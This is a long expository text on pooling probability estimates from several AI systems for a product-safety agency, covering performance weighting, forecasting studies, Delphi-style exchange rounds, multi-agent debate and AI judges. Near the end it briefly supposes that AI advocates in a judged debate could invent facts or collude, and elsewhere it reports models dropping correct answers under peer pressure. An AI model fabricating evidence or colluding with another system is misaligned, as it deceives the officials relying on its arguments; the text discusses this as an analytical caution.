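The *information score* is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. It compares the expert's distribution with a background distribution, often one that spreads probability evenly over all plausible values. If fire resistance could be anything from 0 to 200 minutes, an expert who answers 20, 60 and 100 minutes scores 0.58, while one who answers 50, 60 and 70 scores 1.77.

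An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst can choose the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score. Calibration dominates the weights because it varies much more than information. An expert who gave the wide ranges would have more than a thousand times the weight of one who gave the narrow ones. The final estimate is a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions.

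Poor calibration is common among experts. In 33 studies carried out after 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert who scored above 0.05.

Colson and Cooke (2017) set the weights in these 33 studies using 80% of the calibration questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over all such splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Performance-weighted estimates were less well calibrated than equally weighted ones but about twice as informative. The comparison used the method's own score, the product of calibration and information, so the result depends on accepting that score as the measure of success.

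Robert Clemen criticised the method in 2008. He removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights with the others and predicted the missing answer. In the studies he tested, performance weights had no significant advantage. Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's score, so the expert gets extra weight on exactly that question. Colson and Cooke's result is good evidence against the claim that the advantage disappears on new questions. But it still comes from calibration questions, because the true answers to the questions the experts were hired for rarely become known in time.

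The calibration score also assumes that the questions are independent. Questions about twenty products made from the same panel material might amount to only a few independent tests. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

### Applying the classical model to AI systems

The agency could ask each system for 5%, 50% and 95% values for the fire resistance time of products that the laboratory has already tested. It would weight the systems by their scores on these products and combine their estimates for the new product. The share of the combined distribution above the legal minimum is the probability that the product passes. The test results must be unpublished, since a system may have learned published ones in training.

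AI systems can answer hundreds of calibration questions, which human experts rarely have time for, but the same error pattern gets a lower calibration score with more questions because even small errors become statistically detectable. The first expert's pattern scores 0.62 with 20 questions but only 0.0005 with 200. With enough questions, nearly every system would fail a fixed cut-off, and the best-calibrated one would get almost all the weight. An institution with that much data should use the same number of questions for every system and check whether weights based on the Brier score do better.

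*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke-style weights to panels of language models. The weights helped most when a model was reliable in some subjects but not others, including when the researchers had deliberately corrupted its answers in particular subjects. When reliability was stable, a single weight for each model already worked well. An institution whose questions are all of one kind may therefore gain little from weights by subject.

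### Fifteen models on 254 forecasting questions

Douven tested pooling on yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He asked 15 language models without web access for probabilities. The models ranged from small ones such as Mistral 7B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early 2026.

All 254 questions were resolved between June 2024 and March 2026, so some models could have learned the outcomes in training. Douven therefore based the main comparison on the 94 questions resolved after 1 September 2025, later than any model's training data. Two of the pooling rules had to learn from examples, so he trained them on the 160 older questions.

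| Method | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (learned weights) | 0.241 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Small neural network (learned) | 0.264 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The log-odds mean did worse than the median. Both learned rules beat every individual model, which Douven presents as evidence that crowds of language models can be wise. The second row of the table, which is not in his paper, makes that conclusion harder to accept. Every model scored worse than 0.264, so answering 50% to everything would have beaten them all. Only logistic regression did better than that, and by just 0.009.

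Much of the gain probably came from reducing the models' confidence. Douven searched for a simple formula to imitate the neural network and found one that subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a probability. The formula's output always lies between 27% and 73%, and it scored 0.243, better than the neural network. Logistic regression beat the arithmetic mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its better score came from a few large improvements, as would happen if it avoided confident mistakes.

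Douven attributes the gain to differences in the models' errors instead. The largest weights tended to go to the models whose errors were least like the others', not to the most accurate models. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the pooled estimate. The two explanations are compatible, but 160 training questions are too few to show that the 15 weights would stay the same on a new set of questions.

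Training data also distorted the comparison between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions resolved before its training cutoff and 44% of those resolved later. The arithmetic mean of the five small models had a Brier score 36% worse than that of the ten larger ones on the original 208 questions, but only 9% worse on the 94 clean questions. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the original set and ninth on the clean one. An institution that chose or weighted its panel by performance on old public questions could favor models that had learned the answers in training.

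The prediction market did much better than the panel. On the original questions, the models' arithmetic mean scored 0.266, compared with 0.132 for market prices from August 2025, the panel's latest training cutoff. Douven points out that an earlier test by Schoenegger and others found no significant difference between the median of 12 language models and a crowd of 925 people. That test had only 31 questions, and each person made a forecast at a single point in time, while market traders keep reacting to news and to one another. The agency's systems would at least have the relevant documents, which Douven's models lacked.

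### Pairs of weaker models

Peng and colleagues asked whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. They used ForecastBench, a public benchmark that collects forecasts before the outcomes are known. The 70 models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the questions resolved between July 2024 and September 2026. They formed 16 overlapping groups of models that had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they compared the best model with every pair of weaker ones, 1,121 pairs in all.

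They learned a weight for each member of a pair from half the questions and tested the pair on the other half.

| Rule | Groups in which some pair matched or beat the best model | Share of all pairs that did |
|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pooling | 11 of 16 | 28% |
| Learned log-odds pooling | 8 of 16 | 7% |
| Arithmetic mean | 8 of 16 | 6% |
| Log-odds mean | 8 of 16 | 5% |

The right-hand column is the better guide for an institution, because the groups column counts a success if any pair did well on the test questions, and a group of 18 models has more than 100 pairs. Still, learned linear pooling beat both members of a pair 96% of the time. Panels of three succeeded in 12 groups, and panels of four or five in 11, so there was little reason to use more than two or three models.

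The gains were largest in five groups that contained no model newer than the first half of 2025. In one of them, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a Brier score of 0.180, and the best pair scored 0.152.

Linear pooling may have done so well because its learned weights don't have to add up to 1, so the rule can lower or raise every forecast as well as combine them. In a second analysis, Peng and colleagues used nine groups with at least 4,000 shared questions. The best linear pair's weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.79 in every group. If both members said 60%, the pooled forecast would be between 40% and 48%. The rule was apparently correcting a tendency to give too high a probability of "yes". Log-odds pooling without a constant term can't make that correction, since it can only move an agreed forecast toward or away from 50%.

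If two members are independent and well calibrated, their log-odds weights should add up to 2. In the best pairs from the same nine groups, the weights added up to between 0.65 and 0.85, so the fitted rule moved forecasts toward 50%. Extremizing would therefore have made these models' forecasts worse.

Peng and colleagues tested whether correcting a single model would be enough. After they adjusted each weaker model's probabilities to fit its record, the best adjusted model matched or beat the group's best model in seven of 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only two. Pooling therefore seems to add something beyond the correction. However, they did not adjust the group's best model in the same way, so poor calibration may partly explain its disadvantage. They also split the data by subquestion, so closely related subquestions could appear in both halves.

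### The venture tournament

In the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models to predict which of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and the researchers ranked the projects by how often the model chose them. They recorded the predictions in the autumn of 2025, before fundraising closed, so nobody could have known the answers.

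They measured the correlation between each predicted ranking and the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what guessing would give on average.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini combined | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 combined | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best human expert combined | 0.67 |
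| The best human expert alone | 0.45 |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 |

Only one pair beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its lead was not statistically significant. The larger combinations all performed worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether they included every model, only proprietary models, or people as well as models. Four ways of combining the rankings gave similar results. All four gave each member equal weight, so weak forecasters had as much influence as strong ones.

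Csaszar and colleagues conclude that picking the best model is better than simple averaging for this task. Their results support this where the other models are much weaker. The results don't show that picking the best model was better than combining the top three, because 30 projects are too few to distinguish scores of 0.74 and 0.69. The researchers also identified the best model after seeing the results, and the models' ranking was only moderately similar in a second test with 26 other projects, with a correlation of 0.54.

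The three studies suggest that the agency should fit only a few parameters to its 200 tested products. It could calculate the mean log odds m for each product and fit two numbers, a and b, so that the pooled log odds equal b + am. The constant b corrects a bias that the whole panel shares, and a sets how far to move the estimate away from or toward 50%. Fitting these two numbers takes much less data than fitting a separate weight for each system. The agency should then compare the pooled probabilities with D's probabilities, after the same correction, on products it has set aside. If A, B and C are near copies, it should average their probabilities first and count them as one member. The arithmetic mean for the new product would then fall from 0.48 to 0.34.

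### Hurricane forecasting

The US National Hurricane Center has combined conflicting computer models for many years. A *consensus model* combines the forecasts of several other models. One of the best, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), also adjusts for those models' past errors. Human forecasters study the individual models and the consensus before they issue the official forecast.

The National Hurricane Center publishes an annual comparison of forecasts with what storms actually did. It reported (2026) that its official forecasts for the 2025 Atlantic season generally beat most consensus models and most physics-based models. An AI model from Google DeepMind did slightly better at short range. The DeepMind model was the best at predicting where storms would go over the season, followed by the official forecast and then HCCA, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing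 the hurricane forecast game* (2026). CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, says that DeepMind's forecasts of both track and intensity beat most other guidance in the Atlantic, including consensus models.

The DeepMind forecast is itself the mean of many runs of one model, so its success doesn't mean that averaging has stopped working. The order was also different for intensity in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, HCCA had the best intensity record across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, while DeepMind was about level with the official forecast.

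The models disagreed widely about the track of Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. Four days before landfall, the official forecast had the storm crossing western Jamaica and was 11 nautical miles off. The official five-day forecasts for Melissa had about half the average error of those from 2020 to 2024, according to NOAA, the centre's parent agency. The forecasters beat nearly every model, but DeepMind's model was as good or slightly better. Relying on it alone would have worked very well, but would have meant trusting a model in its first full season of official comparisons.

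A new model has no record, so it can't be weighted by past performance. An institution can ask it every question it asks the panel, but leave its answers out of the pool until there are enough results to calculate a weight.

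## Letting the systems read one another's answers

So far the agency has combined answers that its five systems gave separately. It could also show each system the others' answers and let it revise its own. If D's answer mentions that the manufacturer tested a thicker panel than the one it sells, A, B and C might correct their verdicts. But D, the system with the best record, might instead abandon a correct answer after reading theirs. Expert panels have the same problem, and researchers developed structured methods to address it long before AI systems could read one another's work.

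### Delphi and IDEA

The *Delphi method* comes from Project RAND, an American military research programme, at the start of the Cold War. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher wanted to forecast how technology would change warfare, and there were no scientific laws to calculate from. The method has four steps:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and each expert answers alone.
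2. The facilitator summarises the answers and the reasons for them, leaving out the names.
3. Each expert reads the summary and may revise.
4. The facilitator repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop changing.

Anonymity keeps a famous or forceful expert from dominating the panel. It also makes mistakes easier to admit, because nobody knows who made them.

The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion. Each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate. The experts then see all the estimates, discuss the reasons behind them and each give a second private estimate. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, so an expert who remains unconvinced doesn't have to agree with the others.

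Private first answers prevent the first system to answer from setting the starting point for the others. They also leave a record, so once the true answer is known, the analyst can check whether the discussion moved the estimates toward it.

The results for people are encouraging but mixed. In one case from the 1970s, a Delphi panel's forecast of a new product's sales was off by 3% to 4%, compared with 10% to 15% for quantitative methods and about 20% for unstructured forecasts. Other Delphi panels have done poorly. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) cites two studies in which discussion improved experts' calibration even though they all had the same background material. In other experiments, people who saw one another's estimates conformed to the group and became less accurate. Agreement among a Delphi panel's members doesn't show that they are right, and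 if they are all misinformed, the process may just make them more confident.

### How exchange rounds work

*Exchange rounds* are rounds in which members of an AI panel read one another's answers and may revise their own. Researchers usually call this "multi-agent debate", although the members don't have to take sides and there is no judge. A typical version works like this:

1. Each member answers the question alone and gives its reasons.
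2. A program sends each member the question again, together with its own last answer and those of the others.
3. All the members write new answers at the same time, so none of them speaks first.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, usually two to five times.
5. The majority of the final answers becomes the panel's answer.

In some versions each member reads only some of the others, or one central member reads everything and writes the new answer.

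### The argument that discussion changes nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues that discussion among identical members leaves their expected accuracy unchanged. In its model, each member works like an urn of, say, ten balls, six marked with the right answer and four with a wrong one. The member answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads the answers of all five members, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. On average three of the five answers are right, which brings the urn to nine right balls out of 15, still 60%.

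Any one exchange can raise or lower the member's chance of being right. It rises to 67% if four of the five answers are right and falls to 53% if only two are. These changes cancel out on average, so the process is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value.

The proof needs two main assumptions. The systems that a system reads must, on average, be as likely to be right as it is, which is true of identical copies. Each system must also treat every answer it reads as one vote, whatever the reasons behind it. The second assumption is more doubtful, because people who favour discussion expect good arguments to count for more than bad ones. The theorem therefore shows what happens if systems only count votes, and whether they do is a question for experiments. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the systems' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

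The theorem is about each member's accuracy, and the panel's majority vote can still become less accurate. In the urn example, the majority of the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, all five members have the same urn, so they tend toward the same answer, and the majority's accuracy falls to 67.5%.

Choi and colleagues compared exchange rounds with plain voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model each time. The table shows average accuracy when every copy read all the others' answers.

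| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The Qwen average depends heavily on one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where the first vote was right 99% of the time and the vote after two rounds was right 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both votes averaged about 73%. With Llama, the first vote beat the vote after two rounds on five of the seven benchmarks.

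Discussion did better than a plain vote in one test, in which the copies of Qwen played roles such as doctor and psychologist and answered medical exam questions. The best exchange scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. On school mathematics, with roles such as economist and lawyer, the vote scored 93.7% and the best exchange 89.0%.

Choi and colleagues also tried to steer members toward correct answers. When they stopped members from abandoning a correct answer, accuracy after five rounds rose to about 83%, but enforcing that rule requires an answer key. A practical substitute, in which members keep any answer that matches the majority, reached about 76% after two rounds, no better than the first vote.

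### What discussion does to agreement

Extra rounds also give a system more time to think, which could change its answer even if it read nothing new. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, used a control to separate this effect from that of reading other systems' answers. They collected 2,400 questions on knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety, of which 1,700 had a reference answer. Three copies of a small open model answered each question and then went through three exchange rounds. In the control, called reflection, the copies had the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier answers. The researchers repeated this with three models.

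| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: first vote → after exchange | 88.0% → 89.2% | 77.3% → 77.8% | up 1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers: reflection → exchange | 6.6% → 9.8% | 11.8% → 19.2% | up 3.6 points |
| Effective votes: reflection → exchange | 1.31 → 1.07 | 1.62 → 1.07 | 1.27 → 1.07 |

The accuracy gains were small, and Llama's gain could be due to chance. Batra and colleagues left out questions where a program could not read a member's answer. Including them would have raised the gain to about three points, but only because unreadable first answers would have lowered the first vote's accuracy.

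Unanimous wrong answers became more common with all three models, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. After the exchange, the Qwen panel was wrong on 10.8% of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8%, so about 90% of its mistakes were unanimous. For Llama the share was about 86%. An institution that looks more closely only when the members disagree would miss most of both panels' mistakes.

Batra and colleagues continued the exchange for twelve rounds on 600 questions. On the questions where the three copies had disagreed at first, their answers together ended up worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. After three rounds, the panels had already lost most of their independence, while accuracy had risen by about one point.

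The exchange mostly spread the view that already had more support. When a panel began split two to one and became unanimous within three rounds, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. When the initial majority was wrong, the Qwen and Llama panels became unanimous on its answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, under reflection.

A member's written reasons are a poor guide to why it changed its answer. Batra and colleagues made members answer immediately after reading the others' answers, before writing any reasoning. Among members that later changed their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer at that point, compared with 13% to 35% under reflection. In many cases, the reasoning they then wrote probably justified a change that had already happened.

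A member's reasoning persuades other members more than its answer does. With Qwen, seeing only another member's answer multiplied the odds of choosing that answer over its own by about 1.8. The factor was 3.7 when it saw only the reasoning and 7 when it saw both. This influence is useful only if good reasoning persuades more than bad reasoning.

The experiment used small models, and every panel consisted of copies of one model. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* shows that mixing models does not by itself solve the problem. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groups of three, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each group's vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groups, though in several cases by less than the margin of error. It fell in seven groups on a general knowledge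 test and rose in six on school mathematics.

Members that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues also told members they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce how many right answers the members gave up.

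Discussion raised the score of the group with one model of each kind from 57.8% to 63.4% on the knowledge test, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. The discussion recovered some of the accuracy the group had lost by giving two weaker models a vote, so the gain is not clear evidence that diversity helps.

### When discussion helps

The best evidence that discussion helps comes from panels of different models with similar abilities. Schneider and Schramm gave 202 forecasting questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model forecast alone, read the others' forecasts and reasons once, and then forecast again. The researchers scored the median forecast by *log loss*, which is lower for better forecasts and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. When all three models had the same information, the exchange reduced log loss from 0.501 to 0.481, or 4%. Groups of three copies of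 the same model did slightly worse after the exchange, but that difference may be due to chance. The gain for the mixed panels was the only significant result among four comparisons, which makes it less certain.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas used a procedure much like IDEA in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026). Three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered alone, exchanged short messages until they agreed, and then each gave a private second answer. In one task, they used 14 photographs to estimate how many disks were in a jar. The average of a group's first answers was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, compared with 2.5 for the answer the group agreed on. Showing the models only one another's numbers also helped, but less than conversation.

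The models' private second answers were at least as accurate as the answers they agreed on for all 14 photographs, which supports IDEA's practice of collecting private second answers. Discussion also brought the models' ratings of 100 research papers closer to human reviewers' decisions. Groups made up of copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion.

If discussion works only when members start with different views, a panel of copies might benefit from more varied initial answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, drew ten answers from one model and began the discussion with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct initial answer from 79% to 91%.

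Accuracy rose much less, and the discussion beat a plain vote in 11 of 16 combinations of model and test. Choosing answers for variety discards how often each one came up. If six of the ten answers are right and the other four are wrong in different ways, the right answer starts the discussion with one supporter out of five, and the members then have to recognise it by the reasons given for it. Zhu and colleagues also found that starting diversity was very weakly correlated with the gain from ordinary discussion (0.07 and 0.02).

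Their other change was to have members rate their confidence from 0 to 10. In the urn model, answers then no longer count equally. Right answers tend to come with more confidence, so if a member adds 0.8 of a ball for each right answer and 0.5 for each wrong one, its expected accuracy rises from 60% to about 62.6% in one round. The effect disappears if confidence is unrelated to being right, and it reverses if wrong answers come with more confidence.

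Language models are often overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to state their confidence accurately and to take account of one another's confidence. Combined with the varied start, this beat the plain vote in all 16 combinations, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. Part of the gain could come from the training itself, but the method also beat a version trained without the confidence reward in 15 of the 16, so confidence seems to help. An institution that rents commercial models usually can't retrain them this way. It can still ask them for their confidence, but it should use questions with known answers to check whether that confidence is informative.

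### How to close the discussion

A discussion can end when enough members agree or when they vote. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared four ways of voting with three consensus rules, which require a majority, two thirds or all of the members to agree. Three copies of Llama 3 8B played different experts. The table gives the average score for each type of rule. It leaves out approval voting, which lets members vote for as many answers as they like. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because members often approved every answer.

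| Task | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks, where they report that voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher. That advantage comes almost entirely from reading comprehension and murder mysteries, and the two methods did equally well on the multi-step questions. Consensus did better on reading questions that the text did not answer, perhaps because one sceptical member can delay agreement on an unsupported answer.

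The panels differed in length of discussion as well as in closing rule. Voting panels talked for at least three rounds before they voted, while consensus panels finished after 1.4 rounds on average. The recommendation is therefore a reasonable starting point for an institution's own tests, but the evidence is too limited to make it a general rule.

The same researchers tested other changes on the multi-step questions. More rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, and more members slightly raised it. Having every member write its own first draft, instead of responding to the first speaker's, added 3.3 points. Members that saw one another's solutions after each turn but could not otherwise communicate gained 7.4 points. Sharing reasoning without the final answers lowered accuracy by 6.4 points and made the members' answers more alike.

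### An exchange round for the agency

The agency should save all five first answers before any system sees another's, and calculate a result from them. That result should stand unless tests on products with known outcomes show that discussion produces better results. The first answers are also the only ones the agency can treat as separate evidence.

One round is usually enough. A second is worth trying only if the first brought up something that can be checked, such as a missing test report. Further rounds mostly produce more agreement, and they cost money.

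The systems should see reasons along with answers, preferably as sources and calculations they can verify. If D writes that the test used a thicker panel, the others can check this in the report. A general statement that the product seems safe gives them nothing to check, but may still persuade them.

The systems' names and reputations should stay hidden from one another. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, describing a message's source as having a strong record rather than a poor one multiplied the odds that a model adopted its answer by 1.8 to 6.7, depending on the model. Describing the source as a "professor" rather than a "member of the public" multiplied the odds by 1.0 to 2.2. The agency already knows each system's record and can use it to weight the answers after the discussion, without letting it influence the discussion too. If A, B and C are near copies, the agency should pass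 on only one of their messages, so that repetition doesn't look like wider support.

After the round, each system gives its second answer privately. Suppose D and E now switch, so that all five say the product meets the standard. If the agency treated these as five independent votes and used the accuracy weights, the odds in favour would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 4 × 3, or 40.5 to 1. The probability that the product meets the standard would rise from 22% to 98%, above the 83% needed for approval. Yet D and E may both have switched because of a single message from A.

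Agreement after discussion should never count as independent confirmation. The agency can measure how reliable it is by running the same exchange on its 200 tested products and checking how many of those that began with a split and ended in unanimous approval met the standard. If 21 of 30 such products did, a new product approved this way has about a 70% chance of meeting the standard, with a standard error of about eight points. At 70%, the agency should not approve the product on the panel's agreement alone.

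## Giving the dispute to a judge

The agency can keep its systems' first answers separate, instead of letting the systems talk until they agree, and give the answers and the reasons for them to a judge who had no part in writing them. A judge can side with one system against four because the one has the better argument, which a plain vote can't do.

Giving the dispute to a judge works best when an argument is easier to check than to find. Suppose four systems say that 8,051 is a prime number and a fifth says that it equals 83 × 97. Finding those factors takes some searching, but anyone can multiply them and see that the four systems are wrong. The agency's dispute may be similar. Noticing that the manufacturer tested a thicker panel than it sells might take a careful reading of 200 pages, but once D gives the page number, a judge can confirm it in a minute.

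When checking an answer is no easier than producing one, a judge adds little more than another opinion. In a two-sided dispute, a judge improves on majority vote only if it picks the right side more often than the majority does. In the experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4o did not do this, and its rulings made the panel less accurate.

### Comparing arguments where they split

A simple AI judge reads every answer in full and picks one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, direct the judge to the places where the arguments part:

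1. A program cuts each system's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps that mean the same thing and follow from the same earlier steps. The result is a tree, with a fork wherever the systems went different ways.
3. At each fork, the judge sees the question, the steps that the branches share and the next few steps of each branch. It picks the branch with the sounder facts, logic and assumptions.
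4. The judge follows that branch to the next fork and repeats the comparison until it reaches an answer. It can keep a second branch open in case an early choice was wrong.

In one example, three systems work out how many pizzas to order. One adds cheese slices to pepperoni slices, although the two kinds of pizza have different numbers of slices. Another counts a guest who isn't in the question. Both mistakes are easier to see at the step where they occur than in a full solution.

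Yang and colleagues also trained the judge on forks with known answers, balancing the examples so that the judge couldn't succeed by following the larger group. They then compared three ways of reaching a final answer, using panels of three small models, four ways of organising their discussion, and four tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

| Final decision | Average score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.3% |
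| Simple AI judge | 55.8% |
| Judge at the forks | 59.5% |

The two judges differed most when the majority was wrong and a minority was right. In those cases, on a set of school arithmetic problems, the judge at the forks chose the right answer 65% of the time and the simple judge 7%. When the majority was right, the judge at the forks kept the majority's answer 97% of the time and the simple judge 90%. The judge at the forks also used about 45% less text, because it didn't have to read every solution in full.

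A judge who only picks among the answers can't exceed the oracle ceiling, and that limit mattered a great deal in these tests. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the majority was right 29.8% of the time and the trained judge 34.2%. In 83% of the majority's mistakes, no system had given the right answer. The trained judge corrected 65% of the other mistakes. The method leaves unanimous answers alone, but the three systems were unanimous on 40% of the questions, and only 38% of those answers were right.

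The gain was also smaller with stronger models. In one comparison on school arithmetic, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with the weakest model and 0.4 to 0.7 points with the strongest. No model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the gain for a panel of leading models is unknown.

### Judges that adopt what they have rejected

In most of these tests, the judge came from the same model family as the panel. Kawada and Kellis (2026) give a reason to avoid this overlap in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They gave 12 open models three separate tasks on the same questions: answering alone, checking a proposed answer, and answering with a proposed answer in view.

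Models were more likely to adopt answers they already tended to give. For each arithmetic question, Kawada and Kellis identified the wrong answer that a model gave most often when working alone. Gemma-4-31B adopted that answer 65% of the time when they proposed it, but adopted comparable wrong answers that it hadn't given itself only 6% of the time. A judge with the same habits as the panel will therefore tend to confirm the errors its members share, which are the ones that most need correcting.

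The second finding is that models often adopt solutions they can recognise as invalid. In one set of logic puzzles, a model had to choose true or false for each of several variables so that a list of conditions held. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only means going through the list. When Kawada and Kellis asked for a check and allowed room for working, 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions. When the same models were shown one of those invalid solutions and had to solve the puzzle themselves, they adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected, including all of them in the case of Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every invalid solution.

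A model that rejected everything would also do well on the first part of that test. But most of the models did clearly better than chance on a separate test of single conditions, which included both valid and invalid cases. On physics and molecular biology questions, models also adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected.

The study's tasks were artificial and presented one proposed answer at a time, whereas a judge who sees two opposing answers has more reason to look for a mistake. Most of the models also wrote almost no working before they answered. Gemma-4-31B, the exception, adopted 45% of the wrong answers when it wrote least and 21% when it wrote most. The study shows that a model that can find a mistake may still fail to take it into account in its final answer, but because of these limits it doesn't predict how often a careful judge will go wrong.

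### Choosing and instructing an AI judge

The agency should take its judge from outside the panel and measure how independent the judge is. As with the panel's members, coming from a different company doesn't guarantee independence. Each candidate can answer the trial set alone and then judge the panel's disputes on the same questions. The agency should pay most attention to disputes where the candidate's own answer made the same mistake as one side. A candidate that usually shares the mistakes of A, B and C is a poor choice, even if its overall accuracy is high.

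It also helps to have the judge answer before it reads the panel's arguments. Kawada and Kellis found that a wrong answer close to the truth can make a capable model much less accurate. In one comparison, it cut the share of right answers from 76% to 22%. But on questions that a model almost never got right alone, the same kind of wrong answer raised the share from 0.4% to 16%. Recording the judge's first answer lets the agency see whether the panel's arguments changed that answer, and the agency can use the trial set to check whether such changes are usually improvements.

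Checking the arguments and deciding the dispute should be separate requests. The judge can examine each disputed step and report whether it holds. A program or an official then discards the arguments that failed, so the verdict does not depend on whether the judge takes its own objections into account.

The judge doesn't need to know who made an argument or how many systems support it. In one test by Kawada and Kellis, wrong answers persuaded all nine models more often when introduced with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe". Yang and colleagues gave their judge the number of supporters for each branch and told it to ignore popularity, but leaving out the number is safer.

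The order of the arguments can also affect the ruling. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the branches, their trained judge changed 12% of its decisions on one test and 6% on another, although its accuracy stayed about the same. The agency should run each dispute in both orders and treat it as undecided if the rulings differ.

If the best available judge is much stronger than the panel, the agency should also consider asking it the original question. Its first answer is then the best-single baseline. In the arithmetic test by Yang and colleagues, when only a minority had the right answer, a model that solved the problem from scratch found it in 35% of cases, and the judge at the forks found it in 65%. A stronger model might reverse that result.

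### The case for opposed advocates

In a *judged debate*, two sides argue for opposing answers and a separate judge decides. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave the classic argument for this arrangement in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). They analysed a *persuasion game*, in which people who care about a decision hold information that the decision maker lacks. These interested parties can withhold facts, but the decision maker will find out if they make false claims.

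Even a single interested party may reveal everything if the decision maker is sceptical enough. Suppose a manufacturer knows its product's fire resistance time and can prove it to a safety agency. If the manufacturer says nothing, the agency assumes the time is bad. Any manufacturer whose time is better than the agency's assumption then has a reason to reveal it, which makes silence look worse still. Eventually only a manufacturer with the worst possible time has nothing to gain by speaking. This requires the agency to know what the manufacturer wants and what kind of information it has.

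Opposed advocates reduce the need for such a sophisticated judge. If the agency is about to approve a dangerous product, a competitor gains by revealing the failed test, and if it is about to reject a safe one, the manufacturer gains by revealing the successful test. Either way, someone has both the evidence and a reason to reveal it, so the agency makes the decision it would have made with full information.

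AI advocates can break each of the conditions behind this result. A language model can invent a fact, so the judge needs sources it can check. Two copies of one model may share a gap in their knowledge, and then neither can reveal the missing fact. The advocates' interests are opposed only because someone has instructed or trained them to argue for opposite answers, and the result no longer holds if they collude.

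### When only the debaters can read the evidence

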